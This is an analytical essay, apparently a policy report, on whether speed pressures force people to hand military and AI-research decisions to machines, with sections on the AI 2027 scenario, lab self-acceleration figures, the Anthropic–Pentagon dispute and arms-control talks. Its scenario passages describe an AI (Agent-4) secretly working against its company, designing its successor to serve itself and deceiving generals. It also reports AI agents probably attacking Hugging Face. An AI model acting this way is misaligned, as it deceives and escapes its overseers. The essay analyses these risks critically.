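In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to build the next and competes with a Chinese company, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people. Tests then suggest Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to a weaker model, but managers fear DeepCent, two months behind, would take the lead.

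After a leak to the press, the government sets up a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AI systems make the same argument.

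People could have stopped the handover when the safety team asked for a pause, at the vote, or when China made its offer. Rivalry explains the first two failures better than the third. With a two-month lead, the company should be able to pause for about two months before DeepCent catches up, provided DeepCent doesn't speed up or steal the newer model, yet the managers treat any pause as a defeat. When China makes its offer, the United States is ahead and chooses to continue. By the time the generals give way, their evidence about the rival comes from an AI with its own reasons to exaggerate, so they can no longer check the tempo argument's first premise, that the rival will act at machine speed.

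Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote an ending in which the committee slows down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI whose reasoning people can read. It stays ahead and makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer slowing down to racing, though they don't recommend everything in either ending. Because they wrote both endings, the better outcome in this one isn't evidence that slowing down would work.

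A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each a month behind. Any company that slows down loses to the others. This makes a voluntary pause harder, but because all three are American, one government could impose the same delay on all of them.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a path to disaster in which the machines follow their orders. Armies adopt drones to save money and soldiers' lives, then let AI run fleets of tens of millions because people can't coordinate so many. To look tough in negotiations, leaders write "red lines" into the software. Crossing one triggers an excessive counterattack, which crosses another, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The paper deliberately offers no solutions.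 As in the earlier example of automated replies that grow by a fifth each time, the best time to prevent this is probably when people decide how strongly the software should respond.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own post put the share below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work counted as led by Claude. The figure is therefore evidence of rapid delegation, but not that the company has taken its people out of the loop.

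Almost all such figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Reports of that evidence also differ. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

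METR carried out a partial outside check between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic now does in one year what used to take about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which suggests that such impressions are a poor guide to the overall effect.

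METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the cuts partly by saying that the details would help others go faster. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

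The result is roughly in line with AI 2027, in which AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR, however, looked at how quickly whole models improve, not just algorithms. It also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, so a company can apparently gain a lot of speed while its staff direct the work. Nobody has published a comparison with a laboratory where they no longer do.

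### What else limits the pace

Critics can argue that an organisation is only as fast as its slowest step, which is often something other than a decision. Under Amdahl's law, a version of this idea from programming, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code.

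This supports the tempo argument as well as limiting it. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one to review. If AI writes ten times as fast, the total falls from 5 days to 1.4, and the review's share of it rises from 20% to 71%. Dropping the review would now make the process 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times before. Automating the work around a person makes that person account for more of the total time, even if they work no slower. Better tools that halved the review time would bring the total down to 0.9 days and leave the reviewer in place.

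"AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, includes such limits. OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up research on algorithms only fourfold, partly because experiments need computing power. In June 2027, removing the remaining human researchers would halve the pace of research, so even a company in a hurry would keep them. Three months later, people can barely follow the work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently think that bottlenecks delay the handover but don't prevent it.

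According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future in which people keep setting the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic sees itself on that path. If that arrangement is stable, a company could match its rivals' speed without giving up authority over its goals. It is less clear that the 100 people could understand what their company was doing.

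### Customers, courts and allies

Others may punish organisations that let AI decide unsupervised. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one company keeps its model's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. Companies can also suffer directly. A faulty program lost Knight Capital more than $460 million, far more than its $12 million fine.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this pressure will last, because strikes lose their force when AI can replace the strikers, and boycotts do when customers have less money. AI 2027 also describes a backlash, in which OpenBrain's net approval is −35%, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The backlash leads to the oversight committee, which then votes to carry on. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI institute its models before deployment, but it defined deployment to exclude use inside the company,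 so the institute learned nothing.

Customers and courts can respond only to decisions they can see. They are more likely to notice a bank letting AI refuse loans than a laboratory letting AI design its next model. None of these works measures how much more customers would pay for human oversight, so the strength of this pressure is unknown.

### An AI that does not share its owner's aims

A company that hands authority to an AI gains nothing from its speed if the AI pursues other goals. In the AI 2027 ending where the committee keeps Agent-4, OpenBrain stays ahead of DeepCent but loses control to its own system. Some people who want to race acknowledge the danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and also to avert the existential risks that remain "for any winner". In Perry World House's *The Artificial General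 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider whether the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI is the greater danger.

The less worried members of the fictional committee reply that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, while the rival is certainly close behind. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Suppose an AI that takes control does 100 units of harm and racing carries a 20% risk of that, so its expected harm is 20. Pausing cuts one's own risk to 5% but gives the rival a 30% chance of winning with an AI that still carries a 20% risk. If a rival's victory with a well-behaved AI does 30 units of harm, pausing has an expected harm of about 17, so pausing is better. If that victory is as bad as an AI taking control, pausing has an expected harm of 33.5, so racing is better. Racing is also better if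 the victory does 30 units of harm but the risk from racing is only 10% for both sides.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. In this example, a joint pause that cut both sides' risk to 5% would do better than either choice, which is why most proposals to slow down ask rivals to slow down together. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a laboratory has little reason to assume the risk from its own AI is close to zero.

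## Who argues that speed compels autonomy, and what they gain

Real governments mostly learn about their rivals from people, whereas the generals in AI 2027 rely on an AI's word about China. Some of the people who inform governments sell weapons, run for office or need a bigger budget. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or closer than the evidence supports. A fair test is whether the claim went beyond the evidence the speaker had at the time, and whether the speaker stood to gain from it.

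A speaker who profits from a claim can still be right. The profit matters most when listeners have to take the claim on trust, whereas a photograph of the rival's weapons would be equally good evidence whoever produced it. As an invented example, suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a disinterested expert would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing the expert make it should raise the chance to 79%. If the speaker sells the remedy, and would make the claim just as often if it were true but 60% of the time if it were false, the chance rises only to 39%.

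### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, Western guests at a Soviet air display counted 28 of the new Bison heavy bombers. According to the usual account, many were the same planes flying past twice. American intelligence forecast several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, warned at Senate hearings in 1956 that the Soviet Union would pull ahead. The chairman, Stuart Symington, had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. From July 1956, U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet airfields showed far too few bombers to fit the forecasts. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960.

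After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, forecasters turned to missiles. One official estimate allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union for U.S. intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

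The Air Force and several politicians gained from claims of a bomber gap and a missile gap, but that doesn't prove they were lying. Nobody in the West could count Soviet bombers in 1955, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted people to believe his boasts about missiles. Eisenhower had seen U-2 photographs by 1960, but they were secret and incomplete. The forecasters' main error was to treat what the Soviet Union could build as what it would build. Advocates of the tempo argument reason similarly when they treat what a rival could automate as what it will automate.

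### The advocates and their positions

Robert Work was promoting a Pentagon programme to regain America's technological lead through AI and robots when he asked about rivals who "go to Terminators". In August 2017, soon after leaving office, he joined the board of Raytheon, which makes Patriot. Work liked to cite General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, who had said that a fully robotic unit might one day fight independently. Gerasimov was making a forecast about Russia, and he had his own forces to fund. When Frank Kendall said in 2023 that a side with a human in the loop would lose, he led an Air Force that planned to buy at least 1,000 drones to fly beside its fighters. That gave him a reason to stress speed, though he may have wanted the drones because he already believed the argument.

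Amir Husain had a more direct commercial interest. *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) developed the hyperwar argument in a journal of the US National Defense University. His biography in the article identified him as founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, and founding chief executive of its joint venture with Boeing. He cited SparkCognition's own work on air combat as evidence that "AI eventually wins". He then asked the Pentagon to pay start-ups to innovate, buy autonomy from young companies when it upgrades old equipment, and fund small firms quickly and directly, adding that $50,000 was "not an incentive".

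Husain's conclusion about hyperwar went further than his evidence. He listed ten developments, mostly in other countries' drone programmes, under a heading that declared the future autonomous. Russia's 80 drones over Syria were gathering information, and he described the Turkish drones that destroyed Armenian armour as controlled by pilots hundreds of miles away. These examples show that unmanned aircraft were spreading, but a remotely piloted drone still has a person in the loop. He also wrote that a small force under AI control could "always" outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one, a claim no war had tested.

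His argument about cost was much better. He compared an attack helicopter at $100–125 million with a Turkish drone at about $2 million, so one helicopter cost as much as at least 50 drones. The war in Ukraine has since borne out his view that cheap unmanned aircraft would matter, though more because of their numbers than the speed of their decisions. He was selling AI and stood to profit from both arguments, but his claim about speed went further than the evidence.

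The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, had similar conflicts of interest. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former head of Google who still owned a large stake in its parent company. Work was vice-chair, and the members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that defending without AI against opponents who use it was an "invitation to disaster". It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons and recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

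Congress would have struggled to find enough AI expertise without appointing people from companies that would benefit. The commission also urged the United States to affirm publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which suggests it did not want to automate everything. Its warning is well supported for missile defence and for some steps in cyber defence, but for drone swarms it was a forecast.

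The money involved has grown. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir, the maker of Maven, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Cipher Brief put the Pentagon's bet on AI and autonomous weapons at $55 billion. It reports that Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether the rules were keeping pace with the growth of DAWG, the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare. Michael replied that the rules needed updating, partly because of "what's possible by the adversary" and partly because of lessons from Iran. Like the bomber forecasts, the first reason concerns what an enemy could do.

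### What China and Russia have said about human control

The tempo argument assumes a rival that will remove people from its decisions. Chinese officials have said they don't want to do this, but they define the weapons they oppose narrowly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, China said a ban should cover lethal weapons that act without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn and expand their own abilities. A weapon that a person could still call off would fall outside this definition, so China could field most of what Work feared without contradicting its stated position.

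Some Chinese military writers expect machines to replace human judgment, as the researchers in *PLA Daily* did, but others doubt that AI is ready. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust. American advocates of speed quote the first group far more often.

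Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, telling the Geneva talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. This position commits Russia to very little, and with Perimeter, Moscow has been willing to automate part of a nuclear launch. Russia's equipment has fallen short of its generals' forecasts. Operators of the Uran-9, an armed, remote-controlled vehicle that Russia tried out in Syria, repeatedly lost contact with it. A rifle-carrying robot dog that Chinese troops showed off in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia was also remote-controlled.

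This evidence shows that both countries want more autonomy, but not that either routinely attacks without human approval. It could overstate or understate how far they have gone. Governments hide their best weapons, and while satellite photographs settled the missile gap debate by showing how many launchers there were, they can't show whether a drone's software requires human permission to attack.

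Exaggeration can also change what rivals do. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study AI policy, argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. In the assurance game described earlier, a side should delegate once it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will. If a senior American says that keeping people in the loop means losing, and Chinese planners raise their estimate of that chance from 20% to 40%, they now have a reason to delegate. American analysts would then have better evidence for the original claim.

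### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over two contract terms made public much of what officials and Anthropic had said in private. The main record is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

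Michael's best argument was about speed. SecurityWeek reports that he told a podcast the United States might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The planned Golden Dome defence would try to hit the missile from space before it released decoys. To illustrate with invented times, if sensors needed 20 seconds to confirm the launch and the interceptor needed 60 to arrive, ten seconds would be left to decide. Michael considered automatic fire low-risk in this case because the target would be an attacking missile in space.

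He is probably right about that case, which is the weakest and best-supported version of the tempo argument. But he told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was open to his point about missile defence, so the example does little to explain why talks failed. It also doesn't show that missile defence needs a language model, since Patriot and Phalanx have been able to fire automatically for decades without one.

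The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic asked for. According to an unnamed defence official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked at a meeting about a nuclear missile heading for the United States and answered that the military could call the company. Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had wanted a real-time call before any exception to their limits. Such a call would be useless in a 90-second window, though the two sides could have agreed on exceptions beforehand. Anthropic later said it had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two limits concerned broad kinds of use.

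In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" and that proper safeguards don't exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make AI more reliable. He was disputing only the tempo argument's fifth premise, about the consequences of failures, and only for now.

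Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" either, according to Fox News. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had been alarmed to find the department depending on one supplier whose software might refuse a task in the middle of a fight. That dependence would be a weakness against a slow enemy too. Judging by both sides' public positions, the dispute is mostly about who sets the limits.

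### What the courts decided

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from his department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Together the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

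Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would. She noted that Anthropic cannot see or alter a model once the military has installed it. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had e-mailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". She said the department was free to choose another supplier.

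On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counted. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.

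Both courts considered much the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin's order adds that the agency was using the commercial version, that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government won even though it dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after installation.

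The courts decided what two laws mean and how far to trust an official's judgment about a supplier, but neither ruled on whether a fast enemy makes autonomous weapons necessary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

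### The same test for the critics

The Pentagon's claims about Anthropic sometimes went further than its documents. Michael's memo said that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, but Lin found no evidence of this beyond the two limits and the offer of exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports Michael saying on 20 November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been describing the terms before Anthropic dropped most of them. If a supply-chain-risk label like this one stands, the department gains bargaining power over every AI supplier.

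Anthropic has interests too. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so the $200 million contract was a small loss. Refusing also strengthened its reputation for caution, which helps it win customers and recruit staff. But Anthropic says its exclusion from military work has lost it billions in business, and Hegseth had threatened that wider ban before Amodei's final refusal, so profit alone explains the choice poorly.

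Maven's errors in recognising objects and the unworkable plans from the Air Force's trials lend some support to Amodei's claim about reliability. Still, Anthropic's judgment of Claude rests largely on its own tests, which outsiders can't fully check. Amodei also uses the language of a race in his statement, writing of defeating "autocratic adversaries" and defending America's lead. He supports limits on chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

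A company that warns about how powerful AI is becoming may also be advertising its product, but its warnings can be used against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's warnings against it in the appeal. Thayer (2026) makes that side's more persuasive argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin accepted the department may do.

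Campaigners against autonomous weapons depend on donations and attention, so they also gain when the danger looks close. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down students. No army was known to have such a weapon, and the film's realistic style made it look nearer than the evidence justified. The campaigners and the forecasters of hyperwar agreed that machines would soon kill without human decisions, though the campaigners wanted a ban and the forecasters wanted funding. If those weapons turned out to be decades away, the tempo argument would lose its first premise, but the campaigners could still argue on moral grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

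## Agreements between rivals to limit automated decisions

In an assurance game, a government that prefers restraint may still delegate decisions to machines because it expects its rival to do so. An agreement can change that expectation, but only if each side trusts the other to keep it. The United States and China have made promises to each other about nuclear launch and major operations, but no great power has accepted a binding limit on automating decisions made within seconds, which are central to the tempo argument.

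### Promises between Washington and Beijing

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Chinese government's summary of the meeting contained a similar statement, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

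This was a political statement, with no definitions, inspections or penalties. A president who switched a dead hand to automatic during a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance. The statement also does not specify how much a leader with five minutes to decide may rely on a machine's interpretation of radar data. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither was known to be planning an automatic launch system.

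In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and would warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

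The warnings are about incidents involving a country's AI models, such as agents that escape from a test, so the channel may not cover a drone that fires on a ship. The two governments also haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described an understanding about military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said, more narrowly, that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

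If the understanding covers "any military decisions", running a Phalanx gun on automatic probably breaks it. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a leader could order a war and let machines choose every target afterwards. Both armed forces could probably keep this narrower promise without changing anything.

Neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chinese state media reported Xi's words as more general, saying he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, but the three produced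 no detailed arms-control agreement (EconoTimes, *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal*, 2026).

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, and he would start by working those out.

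### Votes and declarations

The widest support for limits is in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an agreement, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

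In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised to keep people in control of launch decisions, together with Britain and France in 2022 and with China in 2024, so its vote did not necessarily mean it wanted to automate them. The vote suggests that nuclear powers prefer to write their own commitments.

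The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. These states agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out. The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no limit on how fast or how independently a weapon may act.

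### The Geneva talks in 2026

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people.

An expert group finished its report in September 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours changing the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The delay from such a check would have mattered little for a fixed target like the school in Minab, but it would make a missile defence useless. If the draft made no exception for incoming missiles, the two governments had a reasonable objection, but they could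 have added an exception instead of removing the requirement.

The experts agreed on a definition that, according to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by a person operating the system. Lundgren and Wood consider this too broad because it could include missile interceptors, whose debris can kill people on the ground. The similar American definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, along with interceptors that have existed for decades. China's 2018 definition excluded any weapon that a person could still stop, so a ban based on it would forbid almost no existing weapons. A ban based on the broad definition would forbid defences that many navies depend on.

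The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker over the week. Løvold, who works for Lex International, wanted a treaty and openly criticises the result.

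Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had added alternatives to its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters offered to negotiate "an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

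*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the expert group's work will continue until 2028. The group will also recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. It is, but Russia and the United States can each still block one.

Accounts of who objected vary. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately stalling, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept but did not want a binding treaty. It adds that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China, Ukraine and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to.

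Russia's conduct fits the fear that a rival will refuse to be bound. China's position fits it less well, although China may have been willing to be bound because it expected a protocol to use its own narrow definition. Negotiating would have been the easiest way to find out. RBC-Ukraine reports that American delegates instead suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, and that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

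Supporters could now negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the states whose speed worries the others would probably stay out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

### Incidents at Sea for machines

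Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more modest agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. It would cover incidents between autonomous systems and be modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the 1972 agreement, captains must not point guns or missile launchers at passing ships of the other navy or simulate attacks on them. Spying ships must keep a safe distance. Each side announces dangerous exercises in advance, and officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

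The agreement does not limit weapons, and it needs no inspectors because a captain with a launcher pointed at his ship knows at once that the other side has broken the rules. Both navies also had a selfish reason to comply, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. These features would suit autonomous craft, because each side could judge the other's machines by their behaviour without seeing their software.

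In a version for machines, each government would tell the other how close its uncrewed boats and aircraft may come, which signals they give and how they react to a warning. Programmers would have to write these rules into the software, because a boat with nobody aboard can't recognise a bluff or decide to ignore a provocation. After a collision, officers could compare both sides' records at the yearly meeting.

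Keeping rival vehicles apart also gives people more time to decide. If two uncrewed boats head towards each other at 15 metres a second each, the gap closes at 30 metres a second. Starting nine kilometres apart gives the people responsible five minutes to react before the boats meet. Two jets flying at 300 metres a second each would have to stay 180 kilometres apart to allow the same five minutes. Rules about distance are therefore much more practical for boats than for fast aircraft.

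Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft, for example with a light or a radio signal. Knowing that a craft has nobody aboard can calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump said he had cancelled a strike on Iran because killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a mark may also encourage others to interfere with the craft or seize it, so a navy may hesitate to use one. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was close by.

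### Hotlines and limits on automatic replies

A hotline lets one government tell another that an attack was a mistake. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a prompt answer takes minutes, so a hotline can't stop two automatic systems that exchange fire every few seconds unless something else makes them pause.

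A limit on automatic replies could create that pause. In the earlier example of a flash war, where each automatic reply is a fifth larger than the attack it answers, an attack by one drone grows to about 1,470 drones after 20 rounds. If each side may make only three automatic replies before a person has to approve the next one, the largest attack before the pause involves about three drones. Officials could then use the hotline while there is still little damage to retaliate for.

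An enemy who knows the limit could wait until the three replies are used up and then launch its main attack. The limit should therefore apply to counterattacks but not to shooting down incoming weapons. A ship could keep defending itself automatically until it ran out of interceptors, while its captain decided whether to hit back.

The case for a ban on automated nuclear launch is stronger, because a country with submarines at sea can wait before deciding to launch. A country with few missiles in known places gives up more by agreeing to a ban, and it is also more likely to fear a surprise attack. A rival's offer not to attack those missiles might persuade it more than arguments about AI would.

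### What a rival can check

Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites could photograph and inspectors could visit. Human approval is much harder to verify. A Patriot battery looks the same in its automatic and semi-automatic modes, and a soldier can change modes with a switch. Inspectors could confirm that a drone's software waits for permission, but its owners could install a different version minutes after the inspectors left.

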